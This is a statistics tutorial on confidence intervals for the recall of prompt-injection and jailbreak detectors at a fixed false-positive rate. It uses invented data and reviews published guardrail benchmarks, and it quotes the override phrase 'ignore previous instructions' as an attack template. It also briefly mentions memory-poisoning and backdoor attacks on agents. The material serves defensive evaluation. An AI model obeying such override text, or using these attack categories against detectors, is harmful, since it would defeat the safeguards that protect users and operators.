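The number of resamples affects only how much the limits vary from one run to the next. For the invented detector, each limit would typically vary by about 0.17 points with 1,000 resamples and 0.05 points with 10,000. Robin and colleagues found that 2,000 resamples, the default in their package, gave a good estimate of the first significant digit only, and that 10,000 gave a fair estimate of the second. The half-width stays at about 3.9 points even with a million resamples, because they all draw on the same 3,000 prompts. The evaluator has to label more prompts to narrow the interval.

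### Origins in medical statistics

The problem first arose with blood tests. A laboratory chooses the cutoff that gives, say, 95% specificity in a sample of healthy people, then measures how many patients exceed it. In 1987, Linnet proposed intervals that accounted for random variation in the sample of healthy people. One version assumed a particular shape for the distribution of test values, and another did not.

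Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity of a Quantitative Diagnostic Test*, found that methods that assumed a distribution did not adequately account for the error, particularly when the data were not normally distributed, and that methods that did not assume one had low power. They recommended the BCa bootstrap based on simulations.

Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, then compared two new intervals with BCa in simulations, and both had more accurate coverage and better length. One of them, BTII, is also a bootstrap interval that allows for error in the cutoff. *A better confidence interval for the sensitivity at a fixed level* (2017) reported that BTII was by then the recommended method, but proposed two alternatives.

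Another option is to bootstrap a smoothed curve, as *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011) does. In 500 simulated samples, the resulting intervals had practically the same coverage as BTII at FPRs up to 70% and were generally shorter. The method assumes that each class's scores have a single peak. Guardrail scores may not, because a detector can score most benign prompts near 0 and a few near 1.

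It is unclear how much of this ranking carries over to guardrails. Zhou and Qin give 80%, 90% and 95% as typical specificities, or FPRs of 20%, 10% and 5%. At an FPR of 1% or 0.1%, the number of benign examples above the threshold probably matters more than the choice among these methods.

### Comparing two detectors

Separate intervals for two detectors are a poor way to judge the difference between them. If both detectors scored the same prompts, an unusually hard sample lowers both recalls, and much of that shared error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. A paired bootstrap keeps this relationship:

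1. Redraw the benign prompts and attacks once, and use the same redrawn prompts for both detectors.
2. Reset each detector's own threshold on the redrawn benign prompts.
3. Subtract one recall from the other.
4. Repeat, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

Suppose a new version of the invented detector catches 115 attacks that the original misses, and misses 85 that the original catches. Its recall is 83%, three points higher than the original's. With both thresholds frozen, the paired interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to −0.4 to 6.4 points, which includes zero, so an evaluator could not conclude that the new version is better.

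Resetting the thresholds can undo this gain in precision. If the two versions rank the benign prompts in the same order and their curves have the same slope, the threshold errors cancel and the half-width stays at 2.8 points. If their high-scoring benign prompts are unrelated, the half-width grows to about 5.1 points, and the three-point improvement could easily be chance. So an evaluator who wants to show a small improvement at 1% FPR should check whether the two versions raise false alarms on the same prompts.

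Robin and colleagues' package includes a test of this kind, which divides the observed difference by the standard deviation of the resampled differences and compares the result with a normal distribution. In *New Confidence Intervals*, Qin, Hsu and Zhou propose three easy-to-compute intervals for the same difference. In their simulations, these had better coverage and length than an older interval based on the normal approximation.

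The result also depends on which part of the curve the evaluator uses. In the haemorrhage study, the clinical score and a blood marker called S100β were almost equal over FPRs from 0% to 10% (p = 0.8). At sensitivities from 90% to 100%, the clinical score was clearly better (p = 0.005). Robin and colleagues disregarded the second result because they needed a highly specific test. An evaluator who tries several regions and reports the most favourable one needs to correct for multiple tests.

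### Intervals for one point and bands for the whole curve

Repeating the bootstrap at many FPRs and joining the limits produces a shaded band around the curve, like the one Robin and colleagues' package draws. The band is pointwise, with 95% coverage at each FPR taken alone. The chance that it contains the entire true curve is lower. For the five FPRs on the invented curve, the chance that it contains all five true recall values would be 77% if the errors at different points were independent. Neighbouring thresholds depend on many of the same prompts, so the errors are correlated and the actual figure is between 77% and 95%.

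The simplest correction is to use 99% intervals at all five points, which gives at least 95% coverage for the five together. At 1% FPR, the half-width would grow from 3.9 to 5.2 points. A band for the whole curve takes a little more computation:

1. For each resample, compute recall at every FPR of interest.
2. At each FPR, divide the distance from the original curve by the standard deviation of the resampled recalls there.
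3. Keep the largest of these ratios for each resample.
4. Find the ratio that 95% of resamples stay below, and use it in place of 1.96 at every FPR.

An operator who settled on 1% FPR before the test needs only the interval at that point. An evaluator needs the wider band to claim that one detector is better at every FPR, or to report recall at an FPR chosen after seeing the curve. In either case, the evaluator should check the spacing of the plotted points. Robin and colleagues' sample code computes intervals at every five percentage points of specificity, so it gives no intervals between 0% and 5% FPR, where guardrails operate.

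### When two prompts set the threshold

At 0.1% FPR, the invented detector may flag only 2 of the 2,000 benign prompts, so the threshold in each resample is the second highest redrawn score. Which original prompt that score belongs to varies a great deal:

| Original benign prompt that sets the threshold (invented) | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 26% |
| 2nd | 33% |
| 3rd | 21% |
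| 4th | 11% |
| 5th | 5% |
| 6th or lower | 4% |

The interval therefore depends almost entirely on six prompts. If one of them turned out to be a mislabelled attack, removing it could move both limits. The steepness of the invented curve makes this worse. Recall climbs 21 points between 0.1% and 0.5% FPR, an average slope of about 52. With that slope, the variance formula gives a half-width of 7.9 points around the 55% recall, compared with 3.1 with the threshold frozen. Even 7.9 is probably too low, because the curve is likely to be steeper at 0.1% than its average over that range.

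Second, no resample can contain a benign score higher than the highest in the test set. The threshold that flags 0.1% of the whole source lies above all 2,000 benign scores in about 13.5% of possible test sets (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). In those cases every resampled threshold is too low, and the resampled recalls are generally too high. Even with unlimited attacks, the percentile interval would have only about 85% coverage.

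Dowd and colleagues' simulations show how badly this can fail when there are fewer benign examples. The third column gives the expected number of benign examples beyond the true threshold.

| Examples per class | FPR | Expected beyond the threshold | Coverage, Wilson | Coverage, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.27% | 0.08 | 31% | 30% |
| 60 | 0.27% | 0.16 | 37% | 40% |
| 30 | 2.15% | 0.6 | 59% | 84% |
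| 60 | 2.15% | 1.3 | 60% | 91% |
| 30 | 6.7% | 2.0 | 73% | 96% |
| 60 | 6.7% | 4.0 | 72% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the recall estimates themselves are far too high. True recall at 0.27% FPR was 10%, but measured recall averaged 31% with 30 examples per class and 22% with 60. The good coverage at two expected examples is only weak reassurance, because those intervals averaged 59 points wide. Much of that width came from having only 30 attacks. With 1,000 attacks, the intervals would be narrower and less likely to contain the true recall when the threshold is misplaced.

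With 2,000 benign prompts, the threshold depends on ten of them at 0.5% FPR but only two at 0.1%. If a customer insists on a figure for 0.1%, the evaluator can print that count next to the interval so that the customer sees how small it is.

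## Intervals for attack categories with few examples

The invented detector caught all 12 multi-turn attacks, so when the threshold is fixed, every resample has a recall of 100% and the percentile interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, that interval rules out even one future miss. The BCa interval has the same problem for the same reason. A category in which the detector caught nothing would give an interval of 0% to 0%.

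Resetting the threshold in each resample would widen the interval only if one of the 12 attacks had scored just above the threshold. Even then, the extra width would come from the benign prompts, not from the small number of attacks.

Twelve attacks still provide some information about recall. A detector with a true recall of 50% would catch all 12 in only about one of every 4,000 samples, so a recall that low is very unlikely. A detector with a true recall of 90% would catch all 12 in 28% of samples (0.9¹²), so 90% is quite plausible. A useful interval should therefore exclude 50% and include 90%.

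### Intervals that work at 0% and 100%

In the formulas below, the detector catches x of n attacks, p = x/n is the measured recall, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The textbook formula is the Wald interval:

p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n)

The Wald interval uses a standard deviation estimated from the measured recall. When the measured recall is 100%, that estimate is zero, so the interval has zero width, just like the bootstrap interval.

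The Wilson interval asks which true recalls are compatible with the result, and uses the standard deviation that each of those recalls would imply:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z √(np(1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

When the detector catches every attack in a category, the lower limit is n / (n + z²). For the 12 multi-turn attacks, this is 12 / 15.84, or 75.8%. If the true recall were 75.8%, the standard deviation of measured recall over 12 attacks would be 12.4 points, which puts 100% exactly 1.96 standard deviations above the true recall.

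Agresti and Coull simplified this by adding two caught and two missed attacks to the data and then using the Wald formula. The multi-turn category becomes 14 caught out of 16, which gives a lower limit of 71.3%. The upper limit is 104%, so the evaluator cuts it off at 100%.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If a detector caught x of n attacks, the lower limit is the true recall at which it would catch x or more 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true recall at which it would catch x or fewer 2.5% of the time. If it caught all n attacks, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), or 73.5% for 12 attacks, and the upper limit is 100%.

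Anglin proposes a small change to the percentile bootstrap, called the pseudo-count bootstrap. The evaluator adds one caught and one missed attack to the category, then resamples as usual. If the detector caught all 12 attacks in a category, for example, the evaluator would resample from 14 attacks, 13 of them caught.

The invented miss appears three or more times in about 7% of resamples, and four or more times in about 1.5%. The 2.5th percentile of recall is therefore 11 of 14, or 78.6%.

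A Bayesian interval is another option. If every true recall from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the test, the true recall after the test has a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

The table shows all of these applied to the multi-turn attacks and the injections in tool outputs. The detector caught 12 of the 38 injections.

| Method | Multi-turn, 12 of 12 (invented) | Tool outputs, 12 of 38 (invented) |
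|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100% to 100% | 16.8% to 46.4% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 18.4% to 47.4% |
| Wilson | 75.8% to 100% | 19.1% to 47.5% |
| Agresti–Coull | 71.3% to 100% | 19.1% to 47.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 73.5% to 100% | 17.5% to 48.7% |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | 78.6% to 100% | 17.5% to 47.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 75.3% to 99.8% | 19.1% to 47.6% |

The choice of method makes little difference for the tool outputs. For the multi-turn attacks, the last five methods all show that the true recall could be well below 80%, which the first two don't show at all.

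All of these intervals treat the threshold as fixed, but threshold error usually adds little to their width in a category this small. If recall on tool outputs rises by 7 points for each point of FPR, as the invented detector's overall recall does near 1% FPR, the variance formula gives a half-width of 15.1 points with the threshold reset and 14.8 with it frozen. The difference would be larger for a category with many scores close to the threshold.

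### How often each interval is right

Anglin simulated samples of 10 to 250 positive examples, with true rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and measured how often each type of 95% interval contained the true rate. Each bootstrap interval used 2,000 resamples.

The Wald and percentile-bootstrap intervals performed worst, although they are the most widely used. With fewer than 50 examples and a high true rate, Wald coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. With 10 examples and a true rate of 95%, coverage was 40.1% for Wald and 38.1% for the percentile bootstrap. The Wald figure is low almost entirely because a detector with 95% recall catches all ten attacks in 59.9% of samples (0.95¹⁰), and the interval then contains only 100%, which excludes the true rate.

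Coverage also dropped sharply at some sample sizes and recovered at others, because the number of caught attacks is always a whole number. Wilson intervals can have the same problem. Their worst coverage in Anglin's study was 89%, at 11 examples and a true rate of 95%. A detector with that rate catches exactly 9 of 11 attacks in about 9% of samples, and the Wilson interval for 9 of 11 ends at 94.9%, just below the true rate.

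| Method | Coverage in Anglin's simulations |
|---|---|
| Wald | often below 90% with fewer than 50 examples and high rates |
| Percentile bootstrap | similar to Wald, and rarely 95% at a true rate of 95% |
| BCa bootstrap | too low with fewer than 50 examples at a rate of 90%, or fewer than 75 at 95% |
| Wilson | mostly within 2.5 points of 95%, lowest 89% |
| Agresti–Coull | often above 95%, never below 92.5% |
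| Clopper–Pearson | at least 95%, with somewhat wider intervals |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | about 95% or higher throughout |

When the percentile bootstrap missed the true rate, its lower limit was usually too high. This is the more dangerous error for a guardrail because it makes a detector look more reliable than it is. Adding two successes and two failures to the bootstrap, instead of one of each, overcorrected, often making the upper limit too low.

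Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reached similar conclusions about language-model benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the Wald interval for large samples). They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0% and 100%, then simulated 200 test sets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The Wald and bootstrap intervals covered the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals covered it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to the target, and the Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

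The Bayesian interval had an advantage in that test because the simulation drew the true rates from the interval's own prior, which makes its average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates that did not match the prior, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the Wald ones. The Wilson interval needs no prior, so it is easier to defend when a vendor and a customer disagree about what rates to expect.

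Precision and recall each have an interval formula, but F1 does not, so evaluators who report F1 usually bootstrap its interval. Anglin simulated F1 on data with 10% positives. With 30 to 100 total examples, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage. Adding one example to each of the four counts (true and false positives and negatives) before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in nearly all conditions. Bootstrap intervals for ranking measures are also unreliable near the maximum score. *PIDS-Bench* gives none for AUC because its detectors score close to 1.0.

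Some evaluators withhold figures based on very few examples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) presents a software package for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and, based on simulations, warns against bootstrap intervals at these sizes. The package reports no statistics below 15 items, though the simulations only loosely support that cutoff. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, omits its severity score for missed attacks when a detector has fewer than ten misses.

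Arawjo's rule would remove the multi-turn category from the invented results. Reporting the Wilson interval of 75.8% to 100% is more useful than leaving a blank, because an operator can see from it that the detector can probably catch these attacks but hasn't yet been shown to be very good at it. Anglin's results support using such intervals with as few as ten examples, if the examples are independent.

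### How many attacks to collect

Anglin also calculated how many positive examples an evaluator needs for a given half-width. The figures below are for 95% Agresti–Coull intervals.

| True recall | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

The pseudo-count bootstrap needs slightly fewer attacks, for example 138 instead of 145 for ±5 points at 90% recall, and 36 instead of 40 for ±10 points. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many attacks.

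These numbers apply to each category separately. The formula gives the same number for a recall of 30% as for 70%, so estimating the invented detector's recall on tool outputs to within 5 points would take about 320 attacks, but the test set has 38. An evaluator who doesn't know what recall to expect should plan for 50%, the worst case, which requires about 380 attacks for ±5 points and 93 for ±10.

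Collecting more attacks at random is an inefficient way to fill a small category. Multi-turn attacks make up 1.2% of the invented attacks, so the evaluator would have to collect about 12,000 attacks to get 145 of them. Writing or searching for multi-turn attacks directly takes much less work, but the evaluator then needs to weight the categories by their shares of the original mix when computing overall recall.

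### Attacks that share a template

Attack datasets often contain many versions of the same idea. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on injection detection, includes a test of 200 attacks built by inserting payloads from eight task domains into a fixed set of harmless texts, using five templates. A detector that recognises the phrase "ignore previous instructions" may catch nearly all the attacks from the template that uses it, but forty such successes are weak evidence that it would catch attacks from other templates.

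The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between templates. It is 0 when results for two attacks from the same template are no more alike than results for any other two, and 1 when the detector catches all or none of each template's attacks.

With m attacks per template, the variance of the number caught has m terms for the individual attacks and m(m − 1) terms for the pairs, each of which is ρ times as large. Dividing by the variance for m independent attacks gives the design effect:

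design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

The effective sample size is the number of attacks divided by the design effect. For 100 invented attacks from 5 templates with ρ = 0.3, the number of attacks per template, m, is 20, so the design effect is 6.7 and the effective sample size is about 15. Doubling to 200 attacks from the same 5 templates raises the effective sample size only to 15.7. Adding more attacks from these templates cannot raise it above 16.7, which is 5 / 0.3.

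An evaluator can replace n in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size. Anglin recommends a further correction for the number of templates, because a few templates give a poor estimate of how much templates vary. The correction multiplies the effective sample size by (z / t)², where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of templates minus one. For five templates, t is 2.78.

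| Treatment of 80 caught out of 100 (invented) | Sample size used | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks independent | 100 | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| Adjusted for correlation | 14.9 | 54.7% to 93.0% |
| Also adjusted for having five templates | 7.4 | 44.3% to 95.3% |

When a detector catches every attack in a category, the correlation ρ cannot be estimated from the data, so its value must come from elsewhere. If the 12 invented multi-turn attacks were four versions each of three scripts, the detector's 12 successes would show no variation within or between scripts. Assuming ρ = 0.3 gives an effective sample size of 6.3 and a lower limit of 62%. Correcting for having only three scripts reduces the limit to 25%. The evaluator should report which value of ρ the interval assumes.

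Spreading the same number of examples over more templates is usually the best way to narrow the interval. In Anglin's calculation for a classifier with 90% recall and ρ = 0.1, 400 examples give a half-width of 4.3 points in groups of 10 and 9.3 points in groups of 50.

Many datasets do not record which template an attack came from. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for the groups by converting each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and clustering prompts with similar numbers. They found clustering in all the benchmarks they examined, with especially strong clustering in several attack sets from Garak, a tool for probing language models for vulnerabilities. They compared the number of clusters with the number of prompts and concluded that the usual methods overstate the number of independent examples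 by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Their model gives every prompt in a cluster the same success rate and then averages the clusters with equal weight, so a cluster of 50 near-copies counts the same as a single unusual prompt. On one Garak set, this lowered the estimated success rate from 31% to 26%. The interval also narrowed, from 22%–40% to 24%–28%, even though the method finds fewer independent examples. The model estimates the average over the clusters in the benchmark, with 25 runs per prompt, and includes no variation from drawing new clusters. An operator worried about unfamiliar attacks needs a wider interval that includes this variation.

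### Resampling whole templates

The bootstrap can also account for attacks that share a template. In a cluster bootstrap, the evaluator draws templates with replacement and keeps every attack from each one drawn. A hierarchical bootstrap adds a second step, in which the evaluator resamples the attacks within each drawn template.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), an injection benchmark, uses the cluster bootstrap. Each of its 10,000 resamples draws from 90 cases and keeps all instances of a case together. *MemForm* (2026), which tests whether attackers can plant false memories in AI agents, also resamples cases instead of single queries, because its cases come from shared semantic families. But if several cases belong to one family, resampling cases still treats them as independent, so resampling families would be safer.

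Anglin compared the two bootstraps on simulated texts by 5 to 50 people, who correspond to templates here. The classifier's average success rate was 90%, it varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and ρ was about 0.1. When each person wrote about 30 texts, an ordinary Agresti–Coull interval covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, the adjusted methods did much better:

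| Method, 20 people with about 30 texts each | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, adjusted for correlation | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull, also adjusted for the number of people | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 94.7% |

The pseudo-counts add one extra person to the data, with one success and one failure. When each person wrote only about three texts, the cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts gave intervals with coverage close to 95%, while the hierarchical bootstrap gave intervals that were wider than necessary.

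The hierarchical bootstrap gives wider intervals than the cluster bootstrap because it counts random variation within each template twice. The templates' measured recalls already differ partly by chance, and resampling the attacks within each template adds that variation again. The extra width is small when each template has many attacks, and it happens to offset the cluster bootstrap's tendency to give intervals that are too narrow, but it makes the intervals too wide when each template has only a few.

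Neither method works well with very few templates. If the invented detector catches every attack from four templates and none from a fifth, a cluster bootstrap gives an interval of 40% to 100%, which is at least wide enough to show the great uncertainty. But if it catches every attack from all five, both bootstraps give 100% to 100%, however many attacks each template produced, because every resample contains only caught attacks. If the detector always catches either all or none of a template's attacks, the effective sample is only five templates, and the Wilson lower limit for 5 of 5 is 57%.

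Even with less extreme results, resampling five templates can produce only 126 different combinations. The cluster bootstrap also underestimates the variance between templates by a fifth, and its percentiles ignore the uncertainty in that variance. If template recalls are roughly normally distributed, these two errors together make the interval about 63% as wide as it should be.

Economists have studied the same problem in data grouped by region or school. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to such data, discusses a bootstrap that randomly flips the sign of each group's errors, which gives only 2⁵ = 32 possible resamples with five groups. The guide reports that this method sometimes works remarkably well with very few groups but tends to get worse as groups become fewer or more uneven. According to *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018), researchers often consider 30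 to 50 groups necessary for reliable intervals.

A bootstrap can fall short of its intended coverage even with 40 groups. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested one that was meant to cover a whole family of results 95% of the time, and measured coverage of 90.6% to 93.5%. A more conservative method based on the t distribution reached 96.4% to 97.6%.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. The test again favoured the model, because they generated the data from it. Its advantage over the bootstrap is that it allows for templates that might fail even when none in the sample did.

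### Partial pooling across categories

An evaluator can use results from other categories to help estimate the rates for small ones. This approach, called partial pooling, falls between complete pooling, which gives every group the same rate, and no pooling, which treats the groups as unrelated. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which uses partial pooling to decide when an evaluation has enough data, argues that it gives steadier estimates than either alternative, particularly when sample sizes are uneven.

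A simple hierarchical model assumes that the categories' true recalls come from a common distribution with mean μ. A second number, κ, describes how similar they are. The estimate for a category with x of n attacks caught is

(x + κμ) / (n + κ)

This is a weighted average of the category's own recall and μ, with weights n and κ. In effect, the other categories contribute κ extra attacks. The estimate for a category with 600 attacks hardly changes, while the estimate for one with 12 can move much closer to μ. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models' performance across languages, uses a hierarchical model partly because it shrinks estimates based on sparse data, unlike an ordinary regression with a separate effect for each group.

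The five invented categories have an average recall of 68.7%. The table shows their estimates with little pooling and with a lot.

| Category (invented) | Attacks | Own recall | Pooled, κ = 1.5 | Pooled, κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct overrides | 600 | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 250 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Encoded attacks | 100 | 46.0% | 46.3% | 49.8% |
| Injections in tool outputs | 38 | 31.6% | 33.0% | 44.4% |
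| Multi-turn attacks | 12 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 80.4% |

Matching the model to the spread of the five measured recalls supports the smaller value, giving a κ of about 1.5, because recall differs so much between categories. With this κ, pooling lowers the implausible 100% recall slightly and leaves everything else almost unchanged. Pooling would help more if the detector had similar recalls on most categories, but the small categories would then be least interesting.

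Five categories are too few to estimate κ well, so the result depends partly on the prior for κ. A full Bayesian analysis accounts for the uncertainty in κ. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines partial pooling among related subdomains with imprecise probability, which uses ranges of probabilities instead of single values.

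The more serious objection is that a new or rare attack type may not resemble the others. The model assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect lower recall in one category than in another. But attackers develop new techniques because detectors catch the old ones, so a recently invented category is likely to have below-average recall.

Kou and colleagues tested one simplified version of their backdoor detector that scored only how much removing part of the screen changed the agent's decision. At a target FPR of 1%, it caught between 94.9% and 99.7% of the attacks in each of four families, but 43.5% in the fifth, in which the agent learns to click an icon that appears at a random position.

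Suppose an evaluator fitted the partial-pooling model to the first four families, which gives a κ of about 47, and the detector then caught four of ten attacks from the fifth. The pooled estimate for the fifth family would be 87%. Refitting the model to all five families reduces κ to less than 1 and the estimate to 43%. Evaluators who use partial pooling should therefore refit the model whenever they add a category, rather than reuse a κ fitted to categories that happened to agree.

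Reporting both separate and pooled estimates shows readers how much the pooling matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, fitted separate and partially pooled models to its five tasks and used cross-validation to choose the pooled model for its participant-level analysis. For a guardrail, the separate estimate is safer for deciding whether a category needs more protection. Strong pooling would raise the invented detector's recall on tool outputs from 31.6% to 44.4%, even though the detector caught no more attacks.

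## How small categories distort a results table

The invented detector's best result is on multi-turn attacks, where it caught 12 of 12. Its next best is 90% on direct overrides, a category with 50 times as many attacks. Without an interval on each row, readers who compare the percentages will think the detector is strongest against multi-turn attacks. Small categories also distort averages, rankings and comparisons between versions, which intervals on the rows don't correct.

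### Micro and macro averages

The micro average counts every attack equally. For the invented test set it is 800 caught out of 1,000, or 80.0%. The macro average counts every category equally:

(90.0 + 76.0 + 46.0 + 31.6 + 100.0) / 5 = 68.7%

The micro average estimates the chance of catching a random attack when attacks follow the test set's mix, in which 60% are direct overrides. The macro average estimates that chance if all five categories were equally common. Few operators face either mix, and neither average shows that the detector misses about two in three injections in tool outputs.

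The micro average depends on the mix of attacks in the dataset, and the people who collected them may have taken whatever was easiest to find. If the dataset had 38 direct overrides and 600 tool-output injections, and recall within each category stayed the same, the micro average would be 47.2%.

The macro average depends on how the attacks are divided into categories, but not on this mix. Splitting direct overrides into three types, each with 90% recall, would raise it to 74.8%. Merging tool outputs with multi-turn attacks would lower it to 65.0%. Adding an empty sixth category that the software scored as 0% would lower it to 57.3%.

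Each example in a small category also has more influence on the macro average. One multi-turn conversation moves it by 1.7 points, as much as 50 direct overrides do. If the detector had missed three of the 12 conversations, the macro average would have fallen by 5 points and the micro average by 0.3.

Goehausen and Sousa report both averages over their 16 datasets and treat a large gap between them as a sign that results differ between sources. A small gap does not show that results are similar, because the two averages are identical whenever all categories have the same number of attacks, however much recall varies. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, used average F1 across three open datasets as the main result of an exploratory guardrail comparison. If that is a plain average, the smallest dataset counts as much as the largest.

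An operator who knows the mix of attacks in live traffic can weight each category's recall by its share. Suppose 60% of attacks on a hypothetical agent arrive in tool outputs, 20% are direct overrides, 10% are role-play jailbreaks, and encoded and multi-turn attacks make up 5% each. Expected recall is then 51.8%. Its 95% interval extends about 9 points either way, almost entirely because the recall for tool-output attacks, which have the most weight, is estimated from only 38 attacks.

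### Picking out the best and worst rows

Suppose an invented test set has 20 categories of 12 attacks, and the detector's true recall is 80% in every one.

- Chance that a given category shows 100% = 0.8¹² = 6.9%
- Chance that at least one of the 20 does = 1 − (1 − 0.069)²⁰ = 76%

The detector also has a 78% chance of catching seven or fewer of the 12 attacks in at least one category. The table could therefore easily show recalls from 58% to 100% even though the detector handles every category equally well. With 100 attacks in each category, the lowest and highest recalls would typically be about 72% and 87%.

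When categories differ in size, the small ones tend to end up at the top and bottom of the ranking. At a true recall of 80%, the standard deviation of measured recall is 11.5 points for a category of 12 attacks and 1.6 points for one of 600.

Ordinary 95% intervals do not correct for choosing a row after seeing the results. If 20 such intervals are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses its true value, and the most extreme rows are the most likely to be wrong. The correction for reading several points on the curve also works here, which means using 99% intervals for five categories and 99.75% intervals for 20.

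With this correction, the Wilson interval for the invented tool outputs runs from 16.2% to 52.4%. Recall there is clearly poor, even after allowing for the choice of the lowest row. It is less clear that this is the detector's worst category. Recall on encoded attacks is 14.4 points higher, but an uncorrected 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 32 points.

Worst-category recall is also a risky headline figure for comparing test sets, because it tends to fall as categories become smaller or more numerous. The evaluator can check a surprising result for one category by collecting fresh attacks of that type and reporting recall on them separately. In the 20-category example, recall on fresh attacks from the category that scored 58% would average 80%.

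### Shared and separate thresholds

Each recall in the invented table uses the same threshold, since the benign prompts used to set it belong to no attack category. To set a lower threshold for encoded attacks alone, an operator would first have to know which inputs were encoded attacks.

Tool outputs are different because the operator knows where the text came from, so the system could flag them at a lower score than user messages. The evaluator would need benign tool outputs to set that threshold. If the 2,000 benign prompts are all user messages, the detector's FPR on tool outputs is unknown, and the "1% FPR" beside the 31.6% recall was measured only on user messages.

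In multi-label moderation, by contrast, a developer can set a threshold for each label, as with OpenAI's category scores. The negatives for "violence" are all the inputs without violence, including hateful or sexual ones. Each label then has its own FPR, and rows at 1% FPR may use very different thresholds.

The evaluator should also report the FPR of the whole system, because the separate rates for each label do not determine it. Suppose thirteen labels each flag 1% of harmless inputs and any flag blocks the input. The system blocks 1% of harmless inputs if the labels always flag the same ones, 12.2% if they are independent, and 13% if they never overlap.

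### ExpGuard's results by domain

In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a guardrail for financial, medical and legal content and report recall at 1% FPR for each domain, on 2,275 prompts and 1,188 responses. They do not state how many benign items each domain has, but the counts below reproduce their published error rates. For example, 7 false alarms among 253 benign legal prompts give the reported 2.8%, and 22 misses among 287 harmful ones give 7.7%.

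| Domain | Benign items | False positives allowed at 1% | Harmful items | ExpGuard recall | WildGuard recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial prompts | 388 | 3 | 576 | 86.5% | 66.8% |
| Medical prompts | 378 | 3 | 393 | 83.7% | 59.3% |
| Legal prompts | 253 | 2 | 287 | 88.5% | 74.9% |
| Financial responses | 204 | 2 | 318 | 83.3% | 73.6% |
| Medical responses | 187 | 1 | 199 | 42.7% | 47.7% |
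| Legal responses | 124 | 1 | 156 | 66.7% | 71.2% |

WildGuard is an earlier general-purpose guardrail, and the strongest competitor on prompts.

Choi and colleagues do not explain how they set the thresholds, but their results for Llama Guard, an early Meta guardrail, show that each domain had its own. Moving from the default threshold to 1% FPR raised recall from 25.2% to 45.0% on medical prompts, but lowered it from 49.7% to 30.4% on financial prompts and from 48.8% to 38.0% on legal prompts. A single threshold could not have raised recall in one domain and lowered it in the others. The researchers probably set the thresholds on the test items.

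These thresholds are very uncertain because there are so few benign items. Only one false positive is allowed among the 187 benign medical responses, so the threshold may depend entirely on the highest-scoring one. The central 95% range for the true FPR at such a threshold is 0.01% to 2.0%. An error in the threshold could change the result considerably, because ExpGuard's recall on medical responses rises from 42.7% at 1% FPR to 74.9% at 5%, or about 8 points per point of FPR. Pooling the benign responses from all three domains would allow five false positives and make the threshold more stable, but the FPR would then differ between domains.

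One wrong label could have the same effect. If a harmful medical response were labeled benign and scored high, it could set the threshold by itself. Co-authors who work in banking checked the financial labels, but the medical and legal labels come from a vote among three language models. When the dataset was built, all three models agreed on the exact category for 76% of financial prompts but only 50% of medical ones.

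The fixed FPR also changes the comparison between the two guardrails. At their default thresholds, ExpGuard has an average F1 of 92.7% on responses, against 77.4% for WildGuard. But ExpGuard flags 6.8% of benign responses on average, and WildGuard flags 1.1%. At 1% FPR, both have an average recall of 64.2%, so ExpGuard's 15-point lead disappears. At 5% FPR, ExpGuard's average recall is 86.6% and WildGuard's is 82.0%.

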